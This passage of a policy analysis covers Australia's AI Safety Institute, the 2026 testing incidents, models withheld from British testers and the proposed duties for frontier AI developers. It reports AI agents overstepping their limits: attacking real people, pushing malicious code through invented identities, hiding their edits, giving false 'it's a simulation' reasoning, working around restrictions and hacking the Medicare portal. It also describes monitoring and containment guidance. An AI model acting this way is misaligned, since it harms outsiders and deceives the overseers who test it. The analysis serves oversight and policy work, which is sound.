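### Criticism of its capacity and the government's reasons

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the creation of the institute a critical step but doubted that it had enough money for the range of problems it faces. She compared its budget with those of its foreign counterparts and noted that OpenAI alone had spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the institute's four-year budget in less than half a day. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the institute does not need nearly that much. The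 gap is more worrying for recruitment, because the institute competes with AI companies for the same specialists.

Weatherall reported strong support at the Sydney forum for a significantly larger budget. She also suggested government measures beyond the institute, including a legal duty of care for online services and help for people left behind by digital technology, and said public interest research needs computing power.

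Conroy told the same forum that the institute would take on both frontier risks and the harms that AI is already causing, with attention to the most vulnerable people. The two need different staff, because someone who can get past the filters of a frontier model is not necessarily good at studying how chatbots affect lonely teenagers. A team of a few dozen people at most will have to neglect something. Before the launch, the reporter Cam Wilson wrote in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that the body had "no real powers" and that even its choice of which risks to focus on would be consequential.

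Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, was glad to see the institute established but argued in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government was ignoring the two most important categories of risk. Husic, the former minister who had proposed mandatory guardrails, welcomed Charlton's July announcement but then complained to Sky News that the government had "let 12 months waltz right on past us", Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported.

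Charlton defended the approach on two main grounds, the first of which was speed. AI affects many fields, including medicine, workplaces and consumer products, and each already has a regulator that understands it. He argued that strengthening existing laws would therefore produce "faster rules", not fewer. The institute would give the regulators the technical expertise they lack.

The second was public trust. In his June speech, Charlton cited a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. He argued that people who do not trust the technology will resist it, as American communities had resisted data centres, and that safety work therefore helps the industry grow.

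The argument about speed is reasonable for AI products in use, but not for a frontier model before its release, because no existing Australian regulator was responsible for that stage. Charlton's own comparison of AI to aviation shows the problem. He pointed out that aircraft cannot fly without airworthiness certification, but the institute had no comparable power to stop a model's release.

The argument about trust would be stronger if the institute published its tests. Australians who are sceptical of AI companies have little reason to be reassured by tests of unnamed models with unnamed partners. Even a short report on a public model, with methods and scores, would have let them judge the testing for themselves.

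On 20 August, both houses of Parliament agreed to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee questioned Bleich and an OpenAI executive in October.

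## Testing incidents and withheld models, July to October 2026

Three weeks after Charlton told the Sydney forum that Australia's AI Safety Institute was testing the world's most powerful models, a test of such models went wrong at the UK AI Security Institute. AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network targeted real people on the internet instead. Anthropic disclosed similar failures in its own tests between July and October. In September it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, and the press soon reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

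### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks like those the institute had used to test Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. The testers ran seven models on the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. They gave the agents internet access so the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

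In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

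The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down all the runs within about an hour. The institute published its account on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily, an Australian security news site. Because the institute is part of the British government, that government knew a week before the public did. The institute also told GitHub, the software platform where most of the activity took place, before publishing.

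The institute's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). The runs were not independent, so the large gap between these rates may overstate the difference between the models. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity.

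The test's design was partly to blame. The testers had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Nobody monitored the runs live. The institute had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier models, and conceded that it was too slow to reconsider as the models improved.

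The claim that Mythos 5 took everyone it met for part of the simulation is a weak defence of its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the evaluation in a simulated setting and questioned the model about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

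This complicates evaluation, because reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to work out why it did something. If a model routinely gives bad reasons for believing that its situation isn't real, a tester who accepts those reasons will excuse behaviour that should count against the model. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to be in a simulation.

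### The incidents Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed its first cases on 30 July, two days after the British alert. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) compared the British incident with Anthropic's earlier disclosure that Claude had broken into three companies. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems during cyber security tests.

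Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the behaviour was misaligned and that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

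The models acted improperly whether the connection had been opened by accident, as at Anthropic, or on purpose, as at the British institute. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, but the agent in the British case, which Anthropic did not count among the four, had tried to disguise what it had done.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and everyday use inside the company. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

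In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The British institute had taken three days to notice its problem and another week to publish.

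The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because large amounts of data leaving a network will set off an alarm, while a web form usually won't. But the tip shows a weakness of any system in which the developer decides what to share. A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, and Anthropic did not notice this one for weeks.

### Whether Australia heard first

The memorandum does not require Anthropic to report incidents to Australia, and the reporting protocols that officials wanted to discuss with the company were only for public safety crises. A false tip in Philadelphia or rejected code on GitHub probably would not have qualified as one.

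Private notice could have reached the Australian government in several ways. Anthropic could have called Australia's AI Safety Institute under the memorandum. The British institute could have passed on what it knew under the agreement the two governments signed in May. If Britain's National Cyber Security Centre knew before publication, it could also have told the Australian Signals Directorate, its partner in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. This last route seems the most likely, because the two agencies routinely exchange sensitive information and don't need an AI agreement to do it.

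The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) did comment on a different incident on 24 July, before Anthropic and the British institute had disclosed theirs. It wrote that it was "aware of testing conducted by OpenAI" in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models and data. The word "aware" would fit whether OpenAI had told the agency in confidence or its staff had read public reports.

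The Australian Signals Directorate also issued a general alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing those risks. Neither document is evidence that Anthropic shared risk information. The question of sharing such information became much more pressing in September, when Australians learned that OpenAI's models had got into the Medicare portal.

The United States moved towards a firmer rule on 9 October, when President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If American authorities enforce that, Anthropic will have to report security incidents involving Claude to the US government, while the Australian government will still rely on voluntary disclosure.

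### What the Australian guidance asks of testers

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, after the summer's incidents. It is aimed mainly at senior leaders who authorise tests and are accountable for the risks, such as chief information security officers. This focus is sensible because the British failures began with approved decisions about internet access and monitoring.

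Much of the advice concerns what the directorate calls the testing harness, which is everything around the model that constrains and records what it does, including its tools, permissions and monitoring. The directorate wants organisations to build a harness that can contain an agent even if the agent behaves unexpectedly.

The main recommendations match the British experience closely:

| What went wrong in Britain | What the Australian guidance asks for |
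|---|---|
| Testers did not foresee that agents would use the internet against real people | Work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access |
| Agents had open internet access by default | Limit permissions, and use credentials that expire soon and that staff can revoke quickly |
| Staff found the problem through general security monitoring, up to three days late | Plan for monitoring, human oversight and incident response |
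| The institute relied on the models' training to keep them within bounds | Do not depend on prompts or built-in safeguards alone |
| The institute was slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with older models | Use lessons from incidents and evaluations to improve later tests |

One strength of the British institute was that its staff could stop every run and isolate the machines within an hour, a capability the guidance also recommends. The Australian version of the guidance advises organisations to practise this in advance.

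The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't cover AI agents in ordinary business use, which the directorate covers in a separate publication. It is still the most concrete Australian document on how to run the riskiest kind of model evaluation. It would have been more useful in May, when Australia's AI Safety Institute was hiring its first staff, but the institute can at least build its test systems with the British mistakes in mind.

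Following it will cost money, though. After the incident, Britain's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that several of the institute's teams worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and that most testing resumed only at the end of September. Australia's institute is much smaller, and repairs on that scale would probably stop all its other work. The obvious solution is to run dangerous tests on the Australian Signals Directorate's systems, or to let the British run them and ask for the results.

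### Claude Mythos 5.1 goes only to Americans

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences, only to approved users through restricted programmes. Jones (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, that the company had bypassed the British institute before a release for the first time.

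This was a sharp change from June, when a British minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to a transcript of the debate, Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the British would not get to test these models either.

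| Model | Release in 2026 | Did the British institute test it early? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | It had access before release |
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |

In its announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. It did not explain why the British institute, which had tested far more sensitive versions of the company's models, could not be one of the exceptions.

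On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a part of the White House, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to a senior official cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said the administration was doing this "because they're American companies", and called it the policy for every new frontier model.

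This has some logic, because a model that can find new flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and each additional organisation with a copy or an account adds some risk of a leak. But the British institute is a close ally's government lab with a good record of finding flaws in these models, so giving it access brings a large benefit for little added risk.

The claim that the policy was constant is harder to accept. The British institute had early access to Mythos and Fable, and it tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The official's account could still be right if American testers had finished with those models before the British institute received them. In that case, the change in September was that Anthropic released a model without waiting for the British institute to test it.

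Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Britain's Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute continued to "collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to the model. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

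### A request or an order

The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, attributed the decision to Anthropic, which was formally correct. The White House had insisted all summer that companies decide for themselves. An official told Quartz (2026) in July that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and the executive order Trump signed in June only asked developers to submit new models for review.

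The companies had good reason to doubt that government requests were optional. In June, Anthropic had revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a Commerce Department directive, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called rare. OpenAI then limited the launch of its next model at the administration's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". By August, the White House was also approving the lists of partners that could use the two companies' restricted cyber security models, including the list for Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House described participation as voluntary, but the story's sources disagreed.

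Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over its designation as a supply chain risk, so it would have been a strange time to defy the White House for the sake of a British test. The best explanation is that the company did what the administration wanted and was reluctant to find out what would happen if it refused.

The July incident, in which the British institute lost control of a Claude model with its filters off, could have made Anthropic wary of the institute. The statements from both governments and from Anthropic do not mention this, and OpenAI let the institute test Astra a month later even though one of OpenAI's own models was involved in the incident. Britain lost less in September than it seems, because the institute's pause meant it could not have run its most dangerous cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 that month anyway, though it could have run others.

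### Access restored, for now

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and would again let developers give the British institute early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed this in a speech in London the next day. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, writes that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a recent summit hosted by King Charles. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the deal would last, he replied that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

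*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Britain went without early access to Anthropic's new models for about five weeks, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models in those five weeks. The institute could test Opus 5.5 in November and learn a lot about it, but its findings would come too late for Anthropic to fix a problem before customers had the model.

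By mid-November Britain had its access back on the same terms as before. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the AI Security Institute still has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation. The institute has not used the episode to ask for such a power. On the day of Narayan's speech, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to develop good practice with the companies.

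### An arrangement that mirrors the British one

In the spring, Anthropic likened its Australian arrangement to its British one. The comparison was favorable then, because Britain had received deep access under an equally vague memorandum. The events of September make it less reassuring, because the vague terms that let Anthropic offer more than it had promised also let it stop doing so.

Anthropic did not break a promise to Britain by withholding Mythos 5.1, and withholding it from Australia would not have broken one either, because neither memorandum mentions access before release.

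Reports of the White House request name only the British institute. But the official's reasoning applies to every foreign government, and it would be odd for the United States to withhold a model from Britain and let Australia have it. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first, so Australian ones did not get it at launch. If Anthropic had planned to send its autumn models to Australia's AI Safety Institute before release, those plans very likely stopped too. Press accounts of the October reversal also concern Britain, and it is unclear whether the reversal extends to Australia.

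Britain recovered its access because it had something to bargain with. Its institute had tested Claude models for two years and found flaws that Anthropic wanted to know about, its minister had lobbied Washington, and it could arrange for the heads of AI companies to meet the King. Australia has a good alliance with the United States, and Anthropic's wish to build data centres in Australia gives the country influence over the company, but the White House made the September decision.

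Even if access goes smoothly, a rule that American testers go first leaves other countries less time to test before launch. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before launch and American testers have it for the first 20. British testers then have ten days, which is tight but workable for an experienced team with its tests ready. If Australia has to wait until the British have finished, it has no time left before launch. Australia could avoid this by testing at the same time as Britain, but it would need the developer's agreement and staff who can keep up.

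Australian officials can't easily plan around the American review because they may not know how it works. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not intend to publish its framework for vetting models, and that only participating companies would know the details. Australia would have to ask Washington or the companies how long a review takes and when partners become involved.

### The Australian debate on access

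The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, proposed that Australia put terms of access into its agreements with developers. The memorandum contains no such terms. No clause in an Australian agreement would have allowed Anthropic to ignore the directive that the Commerce Department issued in June. But in September the White House only made a request, and a company with a binding duty to give Australia its models before release could have cited that duty as a reason to decline, or at least to ask for an exception.

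This works only if the terms are binding. The memorandum has no legal effect, so adding a sentence about access would not have changed much. It would also help to have terms for periods when Australia cannot get access. Anthropic could agree to tell Australia when it is withholding a model and why, to supply the model as soon as the American review ends, and to share its own test results in the meantime as far as American rules allow. None of this requires Anthropic to defy its government, so it should be easier to get than a guarantee of early access.

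The centre also wanted Australia's AI Safety Institute to have a narrow national security remit. The British incident supports this on practical grounds. Testing a frontier model's hacking abilities safely requires secure systems, live monitoring and people who know what to look for, and a team as small as Australia's can't put these in place while also studying companion chatbots and workplace harms. A narrow remit would also bring the institute closer to the Australian Signals Directorate, which has the systems and security clearances.

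It would do less for access. The British institute made security its focus in early 2025, put the word in its name, and worked closely with Britain's cyber agency, but the White House still asked companies to keep models from it. The remit could also be drawn around the wrong threats. In the July incident, a model given an ordinary test attacked members of the public without being told to, and no terrorist or foreign spy was involved. An institute that looked only for deliberate misuse by enemies could miss such a danger. Conroy's plan to cover both frontier risks and everyday harms avoids this problem but leaves fewer staff for each.

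The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank in Canberra, warned that Australia cannot assume it will have access to frontier models. Events between June and October supported this warning. American decisions cut off foreign users of two Claude models for about three weeks, and then the most experienced foreign testers for several more. Access came back both times, and Australia's closest ally probably has little reason to shut it out for good. But even a temporary loss could disrupt an evaluation that has to take place in a particular fortnight, or weaken the defences of a hospital that has come to rely on a model to protect its network.

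The Department of Home Affairs has taken a calmer view of defence. Its advisory told government agencies to get the basics right first and said they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The British incident partly supports this, since a careful maintainer defeated the agent by reading the code before accepting it. But the advice is about protecting agencies' systems, and it does not help Australia's AI Safety Institute, which needs access to Mythos 5.1 to measure its capabilities.

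The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, treated control as the central issue because whoever controls a model can withdraw access to it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate had also described foreign control of AI vendors as a risk for company boards to consider, according to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*.

The events support the argument about control most strongly. They also show how little control Australia would gain from hosting data centres, the part of the relationship with Anthropic that ministers were most eager to promote. The American order in June depended on users' nationality, so an Australian customer would have lost Fable 5 even if it had been running on a server in Sydney. Local data centres give Australia jobs, tax revenue and some influence over the company that rents them, but the company can still switch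 a model off from California.

In September, Australia's cyber chief went further and called for frontier models to be trained in Australia. This would bring the creation of the model, the most sensitive part of a developer's business, into the country. Australian law would apply to the site, Australian officials might see a model months before its release, and local engineers would learn skills that Australia's AI Safety Institute badly needs.

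The White House official's explanation is also a problem for this plan. The administration claimed the right to see the models first "because they're American companies", and Anthropic would still be an American company if it trained Claude in New South Wales. The US government could make the same request, and Anthropic would have the same reasons to agree. Australia would have more bargaining power because it could set conditions before approving the site, but it would have to use that power early, which it did not do in April.

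An Australian developer would solve the problem of ownership but would be too expensive to be realistic for now. A cheaper form of independence is to become good at the parts of testing that don't need anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri make this case for Britain, and want its institute to do more on testing tools and on ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. Several other national institutes already use the British institute's free testing software, Inspect. Australia could build on the same software, practise on released models and publish the results. That would not give it access to models before launch, but Britain's experience suggests that developers and governments make more effort for testers who find problems.

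## Australia's proposed legal duties for AI developers, July to December 2026

When Ayres and Amodei signed the memorandum in April, no Australian law required AI developers to let outsiders test their models or to tell the government when a model broke into a computer system. Australians later learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government health website in June, and that OpenAI had known about it for four weeks before telling the agency that runs the site. On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese proposed requiring developers to allow outside testing and to report such break-ins to the government.

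### From existing laws to national standards

Australia had proposed binding rules for AI once before. In September 2024, the Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, and published a voluntary safety standard in the meantime. It did not enact the guardrails. By December 2025, the National AI Plan relied on existing laws, supplemented by voluntary guidance and targeted amendments.

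In the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave examples of this approach, including enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act, criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes, and a review of the rules for AI in health care. These measures all address downstream harms and do little about a model still inside its developer's laboratory, where the Medicare incident began.

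Albanese changed course in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He announced national AI standards backed by legislation and warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", as Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce a bill in early 2027.

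As announced in July, the standards were mostly about data centres and copyright. Operators of large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and put more electricity into the grid than they took out. They would also have to minimise their water use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Artists and media companies would get stronger control over the use of their work in AI training. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* adds another aim, to "unlock AI training in Australia". In the Prime Minister's media release, Ayres said the standards would keep AI investments "on Australia's terms".

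Five days later, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a joint release by six ministers including Rowland and Wells, set out a second list. It promised a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to build in safety from the start and act on potential harm before it occurs. The other four priorities were privacy reform, workplace safety, protection from practices such as surveillance pricing (charging people different prices based on data about them), and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

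Henry Fraser, a legal academic at Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the "renewed energy around AI governance". But neither list required developers to give testers access to frontier models or to report incidents. Although the government was already moving towards legislation in July, it still relied on cooperation for both.

### The Medicare portal incident

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It also runs the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can look up figures on health spending.

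In June, OpenAI gave an internal research agent the harmless task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent struggled to find the published figures. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the national health statistics agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server run its commands. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

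This incident arose from a request for a statistic, which makes it more worrying than the July escape from the British institute's hacking test, where the agents had been told to attack something.

The agent retrieved public and non-public files, as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also reported. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached records on individual patients, and the government said the portal is separate from the systems that handle claims, payments and personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles later said the data consisted of totals and averages that the government had since made public.

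In its first email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But in October, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had said the model did obtain credentials. Either the company's investigation found more after the first email, or the report is wrong.

The dates are better documented, because Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from these documents, which gives most of the dates below:

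| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | OpenAI's agent breaks into the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 4 |
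| About 19 September | Albanese's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 4 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 5 |

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June. The difference is probably due to time zones, since it was still late morning on 18 June in California. His date for OpenAI's email, 10 September, matches the documents.

OpenAI sent the email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Researchers routinely send agencies such tips, usually about flaws they have found but not used. OpenAI's email explained that its model had read files and created a test file on the server, but nobody opened the email for a day and a half.

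OpenAI did not alert Australia's AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up to understand frontier models, at the same time. The institute heard about the incident, the first known of its kind in Australia, nine days after Services Australia received the email. So did the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents. Meanwhile, according to Information Age, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

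Albanese revealed the hack on the morning of 24 September, Australian time, and said he then believed no personal information had been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed with the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might be affected. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

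### Why it took 97 days

The public found out 97 days after the break-in. Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking so long to tell the government and for doing so through a public inbox, and both complaints were fair. However, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed the break-in. It did so in August only because it was reviewing billions of old test and training runs, after its agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

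Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He also said the breach was "not super-sophisticated", so a human attacker could have used the same flaw while it stayed open. OpenAI knew by 12 August how its model had got into the government server, four weeks before the people responsible for the server found out.

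Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI took those four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since concluded it should inform people early, even with partial information. According to White, Kwon said staff chose the inbox because they had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI then promised to report such incidents immediately.

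A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Australia's critical infrastructure law requires operators to report a cyber incident within 12 or 72 hours, depending on how serious it is. If a similar law had given OpenAI 72 hours from the day it recorded the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner. Because a company cannot report a breach before finding it, the deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

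A reporting duty alone could weaken developers' incentive to look for incidents. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents, and each one brings bad press and possibly a fine. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of the entire 2026–27 budget of Australia's AI Safety Institute roughly every two weeks. A competitor that didn't search would have nothing to report and would look safer. To avoid this, the law would also have to require developers to monitor their own agents.

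OpenAI had no memorandum with Australia, so the incident doesn't directly test Anthropic's. But nothing in Anthropic's memorandum would have required a company to act faster. At most, it could have given the company a contact in Canberra, and officials had put reporting protocols on the agenda of their planned safety discussion with Anthropic. A contact would have helped in September, when one call to the right person would have saved nine days.

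### The six duties

The government commissioned a rapid review in September and published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, the day it announced the plan for frontier developers. The recommendations and the plan are separate, though reports of the announcement tend to mix them.

The plan consists of six duties, which EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists. Companies would have to:

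1. **Maintain security controls during development and deployment.** This is the duty that comes closest to the cause of the Medicare incident, because it covers a model that a company uses only internally. It could include monitoring agents and cutting their access to the internet, both of which OpenAI did in the affected research systems after the incident.
2. **Manage serious risks from their models.** The company would be responsible, not the customer who uses the model. The law will need to define "serious", or each developer will do so for itself.
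3. **Allow independent evaluation.** Testers from outside the company would examine its models. The announcement leaves open who they would be, when they would get a model, and whether they could switch off its safeguards.
4. **Report incidents quickly.** Companies would notify the government, so an email to a public inbox would presumably no longer do. There is no deadline yet and no definition of an incident.
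5. **Publish a safety and security framework.** Anthropic already does this with its Responsible Scaling Policy, so publication would cost it little. The duty would matter more if the regulator could penalise a company for breaking its own framework.
6. **Keep up with revised standards as the technology changes.** Charlton had argued in 2025 that any rules written that day would be out of date within a year. Here parliament would pass the duty once, and officials could change the standards without a new act. The price is that companies could not know in advance what the law would ask of them.

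The third duty matters most for joint safety evaluations, but it could be quite weak. A company could allow evaluation by giving testers an ordinary customer account two weeks after release. Even a stronger version would only require the developer to give testers access. Someone would still have to hire them, build the tests and pay for the computing.

The government defines frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would clearly qualify, but Microsoft is a harder case because it mostly sells other companies' models. A bill would need a more precise test that is easy to update, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a score on agreed benchmarks.

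The proposed duties would apply to companies as well as products. This is an advantage because a law covering only products on the Australian market would not have applied to the model that broke into the Medicare portal, which was not on sale anywhere. However, the duties would cover only companies operating in Australia. A developer without customers or staff there could still have an agent that reaches an Australian server, and an Australian regulator would have little power over that developer.

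Albanese also proposed a "targeted" regulator to enforce the duties, with the power to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government did not give penalty amounts, a budget or an opening date.

### What the rapid review added

The review looked at how Australia deals with cyber breaches by AI. Its recommendations include considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by a model that its developer or user did not intend. The second category is much broader and would include a model that deceived its testers without breaking into anything. A regulator could learn a lot from such near misses, but if every odd test result had to be reported, it would receive thousands of reports and read few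 of them.

The review also recommended that the government consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches and a "failure to prevent" offence. Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to these cases because hacking offences generally require that somebody intended to gain access, and it seems that nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company liable for not having adequate safeguards, whatever its staff intended. Australia already has one for foreign bribery.

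Albanese said the government accepted all 18 recommendations, but several are only to consider a measure. The government could accept such a recommendation and still decide against the measure.

### From announcement to bill

Some news coverage overstated how far the plans had progressed. White's second article on the subject, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes an announcement of plans, but readers who saw only the headline would think that the regulator already existed. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) opens by saying that companies "will have to abide" by the new safeguards, but that depended on parliament passing a law that the government had not yet written.

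The government promised further work and consultation but, on 10 November, gave no date for introducing the legislation. The July standards already had a target of early 2027. It is unclear whether the six duties will go into the same bill as those standards, which would be quicker, or into a separate one, which would keep them out of arguments about copyright and water. On 1 December, Information Age still expected AI safety legislation in 2027.

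Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was due to report by 30 November. Its remit includes whether existing laws are adequate, so its findings could still influence the bill.

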